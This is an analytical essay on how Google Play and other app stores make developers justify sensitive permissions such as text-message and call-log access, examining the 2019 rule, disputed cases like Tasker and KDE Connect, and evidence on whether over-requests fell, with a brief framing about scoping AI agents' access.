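# How app stores make developers justify sensitive permissions, and what AI plans could borrow

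## Permissions, over-requests and what a demand for reasons adds

An app store distributes software for a platform such as a phone or browser, and the company that runs the store decides which programs may appear there. Google Play does this for Android phones, Apple's App Store for iPhones, and the Chrome Web Store for extensions, which add features to Google's Chrome browser. These companies make developers explain why a program needs access to certain kinds of data, such as a user's text messages, and they can refuse or remove the program if the explanation is inadequate. People who build AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task in several steps by using tools and accounts) face much the same problem. An agent that books a trip may need access to a user's email, and somebody has to decide whether it needs the whole mailbox or only one confirmation email. App stores have made decisions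 like this for years, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### What a program declares and what the user sees

A permission is a named right to access certain data or functions, and the operating system, the browser or an account provider enforces it. The developer lists the requested permissions in the manifest, a file inside the program's package. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) reproduces part of the manifest of WhatsApp, a messaging app. One line lists the permission to use the camera and another lists the permission to access the internet, but neither gives a purpose. Chrome extensions have a similar file. The example in *EmPoWeb* (2019), a study of browser extensions, includes a single entry that lets the extension read and change data on every website.

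How Android grants a permission depends on its type. According to Google's developer guide *Permissions on Android*, the system grants low-risk permissions automatically when the user installs the app. Android calls permissions that give access to private data, such as contacts or location, "dangerous". The app must request these while it is running, and Android shows a box where the user can allow or deny the request. For a few especially powerful permissions, such as drawing over other apps, the user has to turn on a switch in the system settings.

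The box improves on the earlier system. Before Android 6, users saw the whole list of permissions at installation and had to accept all of it or go without the app. Ha, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups 17% paid attention to the list, and only 3% of the survey respondents could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. Asking later, one permission at a time, has limited benefit. Taylor and Martinovic (2016), in *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store*, cite an experiment in which 40.4% of users continued to accept intrusive and unnecessary requests that appeared while the app was running.

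A user who taps "allow" agrees to more than the box mentions. Android sorts related permissions into groups, and once the user has granted one, the system grants any others the app later adds from the same group without asking. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) compared successive manifests, the files in which apps list their permissions, for 2.2 million apps. It found that 17% had at some point added a permission from a group in which they already listed one. Manifests cannot show whether any particular user had granted the earlier permission, but tests on Android 16 phones confirmed that the system grants the added permissions silently in all nine groups. The user's permissions also extend to libraries, which are ready-made code from other companies that developers build into their apps to show advertisements or count visitors. A library can use every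 permission that the user gave the app.

### Why programs ask for too much

An over-request is a request for a permission that the program does not use, is not allowed to have under the rules, or could replace with a narrower one. The manifest does little to prevent over-requests. Android checks that an app has declared a permission in its manifest before letting the app use it. This stops an app from exceeding its own list, but the developer faces no penalty for making the list longer.

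Much of the over-requesting came from confusion. *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) found that about a third of 940 Android apps asked for permissions they did not need, and more than half of those apps asked for only one unnecessary permission. Android's documentation at the time gave permission requirements for 78 functions, but testing for the paper found 1,259 functions that had them, and developers guessed at what was undocumented. Of the apps that asked for the camera permission without needing it, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which needs the permission itself but does not require it of the app that opens it. Other developers copied wrong advice from message boards or forgot to delete a permission they had added for testing. Developers also had an incentive to ask for everything at the start, because an update that asked for more permissions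 did not install automatically.

Chrome extensions looked worse. Rana and Nagda's *A Security Analysis Of Browser Extensions* (2014) scanned 9,558 of the 10,047 most popular extensions, comparing the permissions in each manifest with the functions that the extension's background code called. Almost half (4,602 by the paper's table, or 48%) asked for more permissions than they used. Most of these had one or two unused permissions, while 192 had four or more. Because the scan covered only background code, it may have counted some permissions as unused when the extension used them elsewhere.

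Apps on Google Play were gradually requesting more permissions. Taylor and Martinovic took seven snapshots of the store between October 2014 and June 2016 and counted the dangerous permissions of apps that were present throughout. The average rose from 5.1 to 5.5 among apps with more than a million downloads, from 2.44 to 2.54 among those with between a thousand and a million, and from 3.47 to 3.50 among the least popular. In a typical quarter, 13.2% of the apps that had an update gained a permission and 7.9% lost one. The increases are small, and an app that gains a feature may have good reason to ask for more, so the rise alone does not show that apps were increasingly asking for more than they needed. In 7,574 cases, however, an app added the permission to change the user's calendar and soon dropped it, which suggests that developers were unsure what they needed. In June 2016, 1.24% of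 all apps asked to read text messages and 2.45% asked to read the call log, data that Google would later restrict.

Android encourages developers to explain a permission request on a screen of their own before the system's box appears, and many do. For *SCOPE*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) manually examined 600 popular apps from Chinese stores and recorded 1,031 permission requests, 15% of which came with no explanation. Of the 873 explanations they found, 28% left out something the researchers saw the app do, usually a library's use of the data. One navigation app told users that it needed their location to plan routes and find nearby vehicles, but an advertising library from ByteDance was also reading the location. Nobody enforces the accuracy of these screens. Yet earlier research that Wang and colleagues cite found that users were 12% more likely to grant a permission when they saw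 a reason. An unchecked reason can therefore make users more likely to consent even though the request is no better justified.

### The parts of a justification requirement

A justification requirement is a rule under which the store refuses access unless the developer gives a reason that passes review. It applies to sensitive permissions, those for which the store demands more than a line in the app's manifest. (Android's term "dangerous" refers to whether the user sees a permission prompt.) The requirement's main effect is to move the judgment from a user, who has a few seconds in the middle of a task and can't see the code, to the store, which can demand evidence and refuse to list the app until the developer provides it.

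Any such rule has to settle seven questions. Google Play's treatment of "all files access", the right to manage everything in a phone's shared storage, illustrates most of them. The entries below follow the store's current policy, *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information*.

| Part of the rule | All files access on Google Play |
|---|---|
| Trigger | An app built for Android 11 or later asks for broad access to shared storage |
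| Who gives the reason | The developer, in a declaration form that states the intended use |
| Test | The app's core functionality must need the access, for a purpose that serves the user |
| Who checks | Google Play, in an access review before publication |
| Narrower alternative | Android's tools for opening chosen files, or media files only |
| Penalty | An app that fails the review cannot appear in the store |
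| After approval | The developer must keep to the uses it disclosed |

The test depends on the phrase "core functionality", which Google defines as the main purpose of the app, without which it would be "broken" or unusable. The developer must also promote that purpose in the app's public description, which gives the reviewer something to check the developer's reason against. The developer of a torch app whose description never mentions messages can hardly claim that the app would be useless without them.

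Checks after approval are the hardest part to provide. Google requires developers to submit a new form whenever an app changes how it uses text message or call log data, and it may remove the app or close the developer's account over undeclared uses. But the developer has to report the change, so a strict initial review does little if an update can change the use a month later and only the developer knows.

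### Three ways to count an over-request

Whether a rule of this kind reduces over-requests depends on how one counts them. Suppose an app confirms a new user's phone number by texting a six-digit code. To save the user from typing the code, the app asks for permission to read text messages so it can fill the code in automatically. The app needs only that one message, but the permission lets it read all the user's texts, including bank alerts and private conversations.

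The most common measure looks for **unused permissions**, which an app's manifest declares but its code doesn't need. An app with even one of these is over-requesting. Software can check this for thousands of apps. Liao and Xing (2026), in *Many a Little Makes a Mickle*, checked 9,875 Android apps with at least ten million downloads each and flagged 19.77% of them. The login-code app would pass because its code does read messages.

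To work out R, researchers need a map from each Android function to the permission it requires, and these maps are incomplete. When Liao and Xing checked 30 flagged apps by hand, the flag was right for 23. If that rate held across the whole set, the true share would be nearer 15%, plus any over-requests the tool missed, which they did not try to estimate. Older tools could do much worse. *NatiDroid* (2021) reports that one of them wrongly flagged permissions as unnecessary in about 71% of the independent developers' apps it examined. Tools can also miss over-requests. Felt and colleagues point out that code that never runs still counts as use, as does a call from an advertising library. Because the samples and maps differ so much, the drop from a third of apps in 2011 to a fifth in 2026 is weak evidence that developers have improved.

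Researchers can instead count **barred permissions**, those that a store's rules forbid the app to have. Whether the login-code app's request counts depends on the date, even if its code stays the same. Nothing barred the request before Google Play's 2019 rule on text messages, but today Google names account verification by text message among the uses it refuses. Google also changed its position on apps that confirmed a number by placing a call and looking for it in the call log. It first allowed this as an exception but later announced that it was no longer an approved use. A count of barred permissions can therefore rise suddenly although no app has changed. It also misses any excess that the store did not foresee, and any substitution, in which a developer gives up the barred permission and gets the same data through another that the store still allows. Where a rule allows exceptions,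 researchers can't tell from the manifest alone whether an app breaks the rule or has a permitted purpose.

The last measure is whether an app asks for **permissions wider than the feature needs**, and the login-code app clearly fails it. Its user could type the code in, or the developer could use SMS Retriever, an Android interface that verifies a number by text message without any extra permission. This measure comes closest to what people usually mean by asking for too much. It is also the hardest to apply, because it requires a view of what the feature is for and how else a developer might build it. *Apples and Oranges* (2015) discusses an extension that translates a web page the user has selected, which a developer can build with far less access than the obvious design takes. It argues that even a technically expert user would find it extremely hard to tell from outside how well a developer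 had limited access. The answer also depends on the platform, since a request can become excessive when a narrower alternative appears.

Researchers who attempt this measure tend to use a coarser one. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026), a study of predatory apps and people with limited literacy, worked out the minimum permissions for each of 50 apps from what the app claimed to do. It flagged an app only if the app asked for more than one dangerous permission unrelated to that function, to avoid flagging apps with a legitimate side feature. This test would not flag the login-code app, because its one excessive permission is related to its function.

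A demand for reasons can catch that app, but only if the reviewer asks whether narrower access would be enough. The developer's stated reason, that the app reads messages to pick up a login code, is true, so a reviewer who checks only for honesty would approve it. Google has also started to restrict this access in the operating system. According to Google's *Behavior changes*, most apps built for Android 17 must wait three hours before they can read an ordinary text message that contains a login code.

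## Google Play's 2019 rule on text messages and call logs

Google's rule on text messages and call logs came out of Project Strobe, a review Google began in early 2018 of how much data outside developers could get from Google accounts and Android phones. The company's announcement, *Project Strobe*, gave the first findings that October and also restricted apps that read Gmail. One finding was that people let apps see their messages or calls "with certain use cases in mind", and Google concluded that it should limit which apps could ask for that access. Google already told developers to request only what their apps needed, but it had mostly left users to decide whether to grant access.

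### From the announcement to the removals

On 8 October 2018 Bankhead (2018), a product director at Google Play, told developers that after 90 days only the app a user had chosen as the default for texts or calls would keep access to that data. Google then emailed the developers of apps that broke the new rule. The antivirus company Dr.Web, which lost an app to the rule, reprinted the email in *Throw the baby out with the bathwater?* (2019). The email listed the developer's offending apps and gave the developer until 9 January 2019 to remove the permissions, switch to a narrower method, or submit a declaration form to argue that the app qualified for an exception.

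The deadline was more flexible than it first appeared. On 14 January, Bankhead (2019) wrote in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes* that Google would remove apps over the next few weeks if their developers had not filed a form. Developers who had filed one got an extension until 9 March. Those whose apps were removed could resubmit them without the permissions, or keep the permissions, file the form and get the same extension. Tens of thousands of developers had already filed a form or changed their apps. Google was still removing apps in March, and on 15 April, after months of complaints, it announced changes to its reviews and appeals.

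### Who may have the access

The surest way to qualify is to be a default handler, the app a user has chosen to deal with text messages, phone calls or requests to an assistant. Under Google's policy, an app must already hold that role before it asks the user for the permissions, and must stop using them as soon as the user picks another app. It must also do the job it was chosen for. A default messaging app, for example, has to be able to send messages, according to Google's *Permissions used only in default handlers*. This makes the role hard to fake, because a developer who wanted a torch app to read texts would have to turn it into a working messaging app and persuade people to use it as one.

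Other apps can apply for a "temporary exception." Their core functionality must match an entry on the permitted-use list, and there must be no other way to provide it. The list on Google's help page includes backup, caller ID, copying texts between a phone and a laptop, and budgeting apps that track spending through text messages. Some entries also limit which permissions the app gets. For example, an app that texts a user's contacts in an emergency may send messages but not read them. For apps that detect fraudulent texts, the developer also needs a record of protecting users, as shown by analyst reports or benchmark tests.

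Google keeps a separate list of uses it refuses, either because a safer method exists or because the feature does not justify the risk. The list includes call recorders, predictive keyboards, market research, and apps that locate family members or devices. It is not exhaustive, so Google may refuse other uses too. The policy also forbids developers from getting the same data through other permissions or outside sources.

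### The declaration form

Google's *Declare permissions for your app* describes the procedure as it now stands:

1. The developer uploads a new version of the app to Play Console, Google's website for developers. The site reads the permissions in the manifest and marks any that earlier forms did not cover.
2. The developer ticks the app's core functionality on a list of supported uses.
3. The developer tells the reviewer how to find the feature and supplies a video of it working. If users have to sign in, the reviewer also needs a test account.
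4. The developer confirms that the answers are accurate and sends the release to an extended review, which can take several weeks.
5. Google publishes the release if it approves the request. Otherwise it emails the developer the result.

A developer who ignores the form can't publish any change to the app, even to its description in the store. A developer who needs to release an urgent fix can remove the sensitive permissions and get the update published within hours. Keeping the permissions takes longer, which gives a developer who barely needs them a reason to give them up, regardless of how good the reviewers are.

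The website detects new permissions more reliably than new uses of existing ones. When a developer adds a permission to an app, the website automatically shows the form. But if an app approved to back up texts also starts analysing them, its manifest doesn't change, so Google relies on the developer to submit the required new form.

The written answers can also be weak evidence, because they are easier to copy than a video or a working test account. Truecaller, known for its caller ID app, offers other developers ready-made code for verifying a new user's number through the call log. Truecaller's *Google Play Store app permissions declaration* tells these developers to tick a particular box, answer "no" when asked about forbidden uses, and explain that this method succeeds more often in markets such as India. They write little themselves beyond a one-sentence description of their app. The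 answers may all be true, but a reviewer who receives the same text from many developers learns little about whether a particular app needs the call log.

### The five review questions

In the January reminder, Bankhead listed five things that reviewers consider. The table applies them to two apps. KDE Connect links an Android phone to a computer, and one of its features lets users read and send the phone's texts from the computer. Cerberus helps people recover lost or stolen phones, and once let them control a phone that had no internet connection by texting commands to it. Google eventually approved KDE Connect's request and refused Cerberus's. It did not publish its reasoning for either, so the answers in the table are inferences.

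| What reviewers consider | KDE Connect | Cerberus |
|---|---|---|
| Would an average user understand why this type of app needs full access? | Yes. It cannot show texts on the computer without reading them | Perhaps. It needs only the commands but could read every text |
| How does the feature benefit the user? | The user can handle texts without picking up the phone | The user may recover a phone that is offline |
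| How important is the permission to the core functionality? | Important, since the app exists to connect the two devices | Less important, since the app's other functions still work |
| What is the risk if all apps with this use have access? | Private messages reach a second device, usually the user's own | Similar apps could let someone track or control another person's phone |
| Is there a narrower alternative? | No, because the user wants whole conversations | Probably not while the phone is offline |

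Cerberus has a good case on benefit and on the lack of an alternative. Its case is weak on the feature's importance to the app and on risk. Android Police's *Google's new SMS and call permission policy is crippling apps used* (2019) quotes a complaint in which the developer conceded the point about importance, saying that the refusal "basically kills one of Cerberus heads". The app survived without that feature. By early January the form itself ruled out Cerberus's use, and the developer saw no point in applying again.

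The question about risk covers every app with the same use, so a trustworthy developer can lose access because of what others might do with it. That is reasonable for a store whose reviewers will never know most of its developers. But a published list of acceptable uses also helps dishonest developers choose how to disguise their apps. Kaspersky, another antivirus company, predicted in *New Google Play policy cuts both ways* that malicious spam-call blockers would replace malicious torch apps. A working spam blocker could pass a video demonstration and still copy the user's messages elsewhere.

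Bankhead did not say how much weight each question carries, so a developer with four good answers and one bad one cannot predict the result.

### Doing the same job with less access

For many apps the last question decided the outcome, because Android already offered a narrower alternative. The login-code app described earlier can use SMS Retriever, which is explained in Google's *Automatic SMS Verification with the SMS Retriever API*. The app sends its company's server a request to verify the user's number and starts SMS Retriever, which waits for a reply. The server sends a text containing the code and a hash, a short string of characters that identifies the app. Google Play services, Google's background software on the phone, uses the hash to pass the text to the right app. The app then sends the code back to the server to be checked. The user doesn't have to type anything, and the app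 gets access to only that message.

Google's software still reads the incoming text, so the user has to trust Google rather than each developer. The method works only if the sender puts the hash in the message. An app maker can do that with its own login codes, but a budgeting app can't control the texts a bank sends. This helps explain why Google makes an exception for budgeting but not for account verification by text message.

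Android apps can send messages and place calls through intents, which are requests for another app to do something. An app that wants to invite a user's friend can open the default messaging app with the text already written. The Dial Intent opens the phone app with a number filled in, and the user starts the call. In both cases, the app making the request needs no access to past messages or calls. Intents work poorly for features meant to act without the user, which was the problem for the app at the centre of the best-known dispute over the rule.

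### Tasker and the meaning of "core functionality"

Tasker lets people automate their phones, for example by sending a text when they arrive home or changing the ringtone when a particular person calls. Its developer, João Dias, applied for an exception in autumn 2018, and Google refused. XDA Developers' *Google’s restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions are forcing some apps to abandon* printed the reply, in which Google found automation based on calls and texts ineligible. Caller ID and copying texts between devices were permitted uses, but Google judged them unnecessary for Tasker's core functionality and said it had been unable to verify them in the review. 9to5Google's *Google Play Store has denied Tasker access to Android call and SMS* reported that Dias prepared to remove every feature that needed the permissions and considered offering those features through an add-on from outside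 the store.

Part of the trouble was Google's definition of core functionality, which in 2018 meant the feature that an app promoted most, with "no other feature" more central. XDA Developers objected that a general-purpose app almost inevitably fails this test. Tasker, for example, automates whatever the user likes, so any single thing it automates looks incidental. XDA Developers also pointed out that a developer could move the texting feature into a separate app, where it would become the core functionality. The user would still have the same feature and grant the same access.

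After Dias published the refusal and users protested, Google changed its position. *Tasker to lose SMS and call functionality in January 2019* (Maring, 2018) reported that Google had added task automation to the exceptions by 19 November, and in early January Dias announced that Google had approved Tasker. Wilde, in *Google has reinstated SMS and call access to Tasker*, noted that some other automation apps still lacked access. Android Police argued that Tasker had succeeded because it was famous, while smaller apps that fitted the published exceptions just as well had failed. Google did correct a real gap in its list, but a developer with fewer users might not have drawn enough attention to get it fixed.

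### Lost features and unexplained refusals

Many developers objected less to the principle than to losing features that users had knowingly chosen. RescueTime, a time tracker, wanted only to measure how long people spent on calls, and two thirds of its Android users had granted the permission. It complained that Android made it request a bundle of text and call log permissions to get that one figure. Timely, another time tracker, dropped a similar feature when Google refused it an exception after a long exchange, according to Timely's *Android phone call logs*. XDA Developers' *Google will remove unapproved apps that use call log/SMS permissions* reported that ACR, a call recorder, would no longer be able to use the call log to match each recording to a phone number.

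The case of Ugly Mugs is more troubling because its use seemed to be on the permitted list. The app warned sex workers in Ireland and the UK when a caller matched a database of dangerous clients, and hundreds of them used it every day. Google allowed caller ID, but it refused the app, calling the function "unnecessary or not aligned" with the app's core functionality, according to Android Authority's *Google’s new permissions policy could cripple popular sex workers’ safety app* (2019). The director of the company behind the app suspected that nobody had read the application. When the reporter asked Google about the case, a representative pointed to Bankhead's January post, which described a careful review process.

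The best evidence of how the review worked comes from two nearly identical apps, KDE Connect and a modified version of it called Zorin Connect. Both requested access to texts in order to show them on a computer, which was a permitted use. Google removed KDE Connect in March 2019. Its developers had applied months earlier, and Fella (2019), in *KDE Connect got removed from Google Play*, wrote that Google had refused "without further explanation". Google approved Zorin Connect that same month. Its maker explained how in an email that Vaca (2019), in *KDE Connect listing on the Play Store*, forwarded to the KDE developers. After some back and forth, Google's staff had told the Zorin team to make a video showing how the app obtained the permissions and used them. KDE's developers then filed the necessary forms, and the full app was back in the store within days, according to OMG! Ubuntu.

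The two apps needed the same access for the same reason, so they probably got different outcomes because their developers presented the request differently. A refusal in 2019 could mean that the developer had a legitimate need but failed to prove it, so counts of refused or removed apps include some that were rejected by mistake.

Some refused apps also kept their access to the data through versions distributed outside Google's store. Dr.Web sent affected customers a copy of its app to install directly, and the version of KDE Connect on F-Droid, an alternative store, kept its text features throughout. Google had imposed the restriction through its store's rules rather than the operating system, so it did not apply to apps from elsewhere. Kaspersky warned that users who looked outside the store for their favourite apps would be more likely to install a fake.

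### Google's reply

Google responded on 15 April in *Improving the update process with your feedback* (Samat, 2019). Samat, a vice president of product management, acknowledged that some developers had found the form unclear, the reviews and appeals slow, and a person hard to reach. Google promised to hire more people to handle appeals and to explain in its emails why it had refused an app, how the developer could fix it and how to appeal. Samat did not reconsider the rule itself, and reported that the number of apps with access to text messages and call logs had fallen by more than 98%.

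Samat responded to the charge that machines were making the decisions by writing that "humans, not bots" already reviewed every sensitive one. Ars Technica's *Google Play starts manually whitelisting SMS and phone apps* reported that software flagged any app that requested the permissions and a person then judged the form. The replies to Tasker and EasyJoin, an app for sharing files and texts between devices, share whole sentences. Both accounts could still be true if reviewers made the decisions and sent them out in stock phrases. But a developer trying to correct an application gains little from human review if the reviewer gives no usable reason.

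Google also said it judged its own apps the same way. Bankhead wrote that the criteria covered "dozens of Google apps", and Samat repeated the point, but neither named the apps or said how many had lost access. The claim is also limited because the rule did not cover preinstalled software. Google Play services, the same software that picks out login codes, may read call logs in the background, and Google gives sharing the phone's location during an emergency call as one reason. That may well be a good use, but Google provides it through software that no outside developer can build.

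### The rule in late 2026

An app must still be a default handler or qualify for an exception, but Google has loosened its definition of core functionality to allow a set of core features instead of a single one. Under that wording, a developer like Dias would have a better argument than in 2018, though a minor feature of a larger app would still not qualify.

The list of permitted uses has also grown. In January 2019 Ars Technica counted nine kinds of exception, not including phone and messaging apps themselves. By April 2024 Google listed fifteen, the original nine plus additions such as emergency alerts, hands-free use in cars and protection against fraudulent texts. Changes since then have been small. Later in 2024 Google began allowing exceptions for apps that improve text or call notifications, a use previously limited to default handlers.

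The only clear tightening of the rule is the end of the exception for phone-call verification, the method in Truecaller's guide. Google announced the change in July 2026, and its policy timeline sets the date at 27 January 2027. Developers can switch to SMS Retriever or to Digital Credentials, a newer interface for requesting verified information about a user. Google has called its exceptions temporary from the start, and this case shows that one can end when a narrower alternative does the same job. Still, all nine exceptions from January 2019 were on the list more than five years later.

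## Whether fewer apps asked for messages and call logs

In April 2019, five weeks after the extended deadline, Samat reported that the number of apps with access to messages and call logs had fallen by more than 98%. This is the main evidence that the 2019 rule worked. Ahn (2020), a product manager at Google Play, repeated the 98% figure the following February in *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019*, and added that the remaining 2% were apps that need the data "to perform their core function".

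The rule almost certainly caused most of that drop, since a gradual trend is very unlikely to have produced a 98% decline in the six months between the announcement and Samat's post. It is much less clear how many people the change protected, or what happened to the apps.

### What the 98% leaves open

Neither post gives the starting number, but earlier data suggest its rough size. In June 2016, Taylor and Martinovic found about 2.0 million apps on Google Play. The most common of the permissions that Google later restricted was sending texts, which 3.63% of apps, or about 73,000, requested. The shares for all the text and call-log permissions add up to 12.3%, or about 246,000 apps, but this total counts an app once for each permission it requested. The true number was between the two, so a 98% fall would leave roughly 1,500 to 4,900 apps. The store changed a good deal between 2016 and 2018,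 so these figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

Both posts refer to apps, not installations, so a torch app that nobody uses counts as much as a messaging app on millions of phones. *Analysis of Longitudinal Changes in Privacy Behavior of Android Applications* (Yu, Agarwal and Hong, 2021) found that, of 1.9 million Google Play apps, 64.6% had fewer than 5,000 downloads and 3.2% had a million or more. Suppose 50,000 apps had access and 1,000 kept it, a fall of 98%. If those 1,000 apps made up 60% of the original installations with access, the number of installations with access would have fallen by only 40%. Something like this is plausible, because the rule favours messaging and phone apps that people use every day.

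Some apps are also hard to classify. Google let developers apply to keep the permissions in an old version of an app for people with older phones, if that version made up no more than a low single-digit percentage of installations. Neither Samat nor Ahn explained whether such an app counted as still having access.

It is just as unclear what developers did instead. According to Samat, the "vast majority" of the affected apps could "switch to an alternative or eliminate minor functionality". Those outcomes are very different, since an app that fills in login codes through SMS Retriever does the same job with less data, whereas Timely's users lost a feature. Switching isn't always safe, either. Lei, Nan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Insecurity of SMS One-Time Password Messages against Local Attackers*, examined 140,586 apps and found 36 that used Android's newer ways of receiving codes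 so carelessly that a malicious app on the same phone could get the code. Those 36 apps had more than 230 million installations between them. The researchers were looking for security flaws, so their results don't show how many apps had given up a text permission to use these methods.

Samat gave no number for the apps that left the store, and there may have been many. Taylor and Martinovic found that 86% of apps were not updated between one quarterly snapshot and the next. In data that Yu and colleagues collected up to early 2019, only 35.9% of the apps still in the store had been updated within the past year. The researchers thought the true share was higher because they did not check every app often. A developer who has abandoned an app is unlikely to answer an email from Google, and Google was removing apps whose developers did not respond. Samat's "vast majority" could still be right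 if apps with these permissions were unusually well maintained, or if he was not counting apps that Google had removed.

Ahn's claim about the remaining 2% is close to true by definition. Google's reviewers test for core functionality, so every app that passes belongs to the 2%, whether or not the reviewers were right. Lei and colleagues tested the review with their own apps. Google rejected one that asked to read texts without meeting the policy. It took several days to approve another that did meet the policy, then accepted within hours an update that made the app break the rules. (The researchers made sure the app misbehaved only on their own test phones.) We can't tell from one app how common this is, but the test shows that an approved app may no longer need its access. More recently, Akanji and colleagues' *The Cost of Convenience* (2026) found at least 23 approved loan apps in Nigeria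 that asked to read the call log.

### An independent count

The closest thing to an outside check comes from Akanji and colleagues, who counted app updates that added a permission from a group the app already listed. They used an archive of 19.3 million app packages from Google Play and other stores, dated 2013 to 2025. They found 155 such additions for text messages and call logs in 2020, 80% fewer than in 2017. That implies about 775 in 2017.

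This is evidence that developers became less likely to widen their access to texts and calls, as one would expect if each new permission meant another form. But it can't confirm Google's 98% figure, because it counts permissions added to existing apps, while Google counted how many apps had any access. An app that could already send texts and then asks to read them counts as one addition. An app counts as none if it gives up both permissions, keeps both for years, or asks for both in its first version.

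Android 9 also complicates the call-log part of the count. Until 2018, call-log permissions were in the same group as other phone permissions, such as the one for reading the phone's status, so an app that already had one of those could gain the call log without a new prompt. Android 9 gave call logs their own group. The same request now brings up a prompt and no longer counts as an addition within a group, even though the developer is asking for the same access.

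The regrouping can't explain most of the fall, though. Akanji and colleagues list only 249 call-log additions across all years. Even if all of them had happened in 2017, additions of text permissions would still have dropped by roughly 70%, from about 526 to 155.

A more serious problem is that additions were falling for all kinds of permissions. The number of apps that made any such addition peaked at about 22,000 in 2016 and was between 500 and 2,700 a year from 2022 to 2024. Most additions were for storage and location, which the rule on texts did not cover. Yu and colleagues likewise found that apps' privacy behaviour was already improving as developers updated them. Their data end in February 2019, a month before the extended deadline, so they can't be used to test the rule's effect, but they make it more likely that some of the decline would have happened without the rule.

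A comparison group would help to separate the two. Contacts are an obvious choice, since they are private data that the 2019 rule did not cover. If additions of contacts permissions had fallen by 60% between 2017 and 2020, 40 of every 100 would have remained, against 20 of every 100 for texts and call logs. The rule and the regrouping together would then account for a halving, not the full 80% fall. If contacts had also fallen by 80%, the rule would account for none of the fall. The paper gives 30,591 additions for contacts over the whole period but no figures for 2017 and 2020, so the published text is not enough to make this comparison. The paper's scripts and totals for each group are available, which should make it fairly easy to attempt.

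Several features of the data also make the 80% less secure than it looks:

- Comparing two single years is risky. Storage additions fell from 2,985 to 1,073 in 2022, and the next year they jumped to 8,159.
- Antivirus programs flagged 72.6% of the apps that added text permissions in this way as malware. The trend may therefore reflect what happened to malware more than how ordinary developers responded to a form.
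- The rule applied only to Google Play, but the archive mixes stores. For 22.77% of the apps with additions, the two versions compared came from different stores.
- The yearly counts don't add up to the totals. Thirteen years at the peak of 22,000 apps would make 286,000, yet the study found 381,026 apps with additions. The yearly series must leave out at least a quarter of them, and if it leaves out more in later years, part of the fall is not real.

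One-off surveys of the store are even less help, because their results depend heavily on which apps the researchers choose. Symantec's *Mobile Privacy* found that 15% of its Android apps asked to read text messages, compared with 1.24% in Taylor and Martinovic's count of the whole store. Comparitech found that almost 2% of 2,500 top and trending apps asked for excessive permissions, some of which gave unnecessary access to texts. Without a matching survey from before the rule, Comparitech's figure can't show whether anything changed.

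### Other routes to the same messages

An app can read texts without the text permission. Phones usually show some or all of an incoming message in a notification, which an app with notification access can read. Accessibility services, which help disabled people use their phones, can let an app read what is on the screen. A developer who gave up the text permission and used one of these instead would still have counted toward Google's 98% drop. Google's policy forbids this substitution.

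Within three months of the deadline, criminals were using notification access to get around the limits on reading texts. ESET (2019), a security company, found fake versions of the app for BtcTurk, a Turkish cryptocurrency exchange, on Google Play that June. They asked for notification access and then showed a false login page. They sent the attackers whatever the victim typed, along with notifications from email and messaging apps, which could include the login code. ESET described these as the first known malicious apps to get around the new restrictions. Two of them had about 50 installations each when ESET reported them, so the case shows that some attackers switched to notifications but not that the switch was common. Notifications also worked less well for attackers than reading texts directly, since a notification may cut off a message before the code.

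Lei and colleagues found that Google Play gave extra review to apps that asked to read texts but not to apps that asked to read notifications, so this route was easier than it needed to be. Android, by contrast, let users grant the text permission by tapping "allow" but required them to open a special settings screen to grant notification access.

No published study seems to have measured how many apps replaced message or call log access with notification access. Counting the apps that have notification access would not be enough, because many have a good reason for it. *Exploiting PendingIntent Provenance Confusion to Spoof Android SDK Authentication* (2026) lists apps for smartwatches, automation tools such as Tasker, and aids for visually impaired people. A researcher would have to compare successive versions of the same apps to find those that dropped one permission and added the other.

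Google has since treated these routes as parts of one problem. Google's *Launching enhanced fraud protection pilot in India* describes a system that blocks the installation of apps that may use certain permissions for financial fraud. The system checks for requests to receive or read texts, read notifications or use accessibility services. An earlier pilot in Singapore blocked nearly 900,000 risky installations, but that total is not broken down by route. *Exploiting PendingIntent Provenance Confusion to Spoof Android SDK Authentication* reports that Android 15 also began hiding login codes from apps that read notifications. Those apps can still read private conversations in other notifications.

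### Data that would separate the causes

A better study would start with every Google Play app that asked for text or call-log permissions in September 2018, just before the announcement, and follow each one to the end of 2019. It would need to record the manifest, number of installations and date for each version, and when any app left the store, because the possible causes would show up differently in these data.

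| Possible cause | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Google's rule | The permissions disappear around the 2019 deadlines on Google Play but remain in versions of the same apps from other stores |
| A general decline in requests | Requests for contacts and calendars fall at about the same rate |
| Removal of abandoned apps | Most of the apps that lost access had gone a long time without an update, and then left the store |
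| Android 9's regrouping | Additions of call-log permissions within a group fall, but additions of text permissions do not |
| Substitution | Apps that drop a text permission add notification access or an accessibility service at about the same time |

The comparison with other stores is promising because some developers, such as KDE Connect's, published the same app in more than one store. Apps also have to declare notification access in their manifests, so the manifests could show some of the apps that switched to it.

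Manifests don't show why a permission disappeared. Researchers would have to compare code from before and after the change, at least for a sample of apps, to learn whether an app switched to SMS Retriever or lost a feature. Only Google has the declaration forms, which would show how many developers asked to keep their access, how many Google refused, and how many of the apps it removed belonged to developers who never replied.

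## Google's later demands for forms, videos and outside audits

In February 2020, Google announced that it would apply the same method to location data. It has since written rules for files, installed apps, photos and accessibility services, and a rule on contacts takes effect in January 2027. Google also reviews programs that read people's Gmail or Drive files, and many of their developers must pay an outside firm to test their security. For most of these permissions, the basic test is still whether the app's main purpose needs the access, but developers now often have to film the feature or explain why a particular narrower tool would not be enough.

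### Background location

An app has background location if it can read the phone's position while the user is doing something else. Vitaldevara (2020), in *Safer and More Transparent Access to User Location*, wrote that many apps that asked for this access could have offered the same features by checking the location only while they were open. Google would consider whether the feature had clear value to the user, whether users would expect the access, whether the feature was important to the app's primary purpose, and whether the app could do the same thing without the access. An app that sends safety alerts would have a strong case, but a shop finder would not, because someone looking for a shop has the app open.

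These questions are close to the ones Google asked about texts and calls, but they leave out the risk of giving access to every app with the same use. Google also responded to complaints about the 2019 rule by letting developers ask for an opinion on their use before the new rule took effect, and by giving them more time. Vitaldevara's plan set deadlines of August and November 2020. Google (2020) later gave developers until 18 January 2021, or 29 March if they had first published the app before 16 April 2020.

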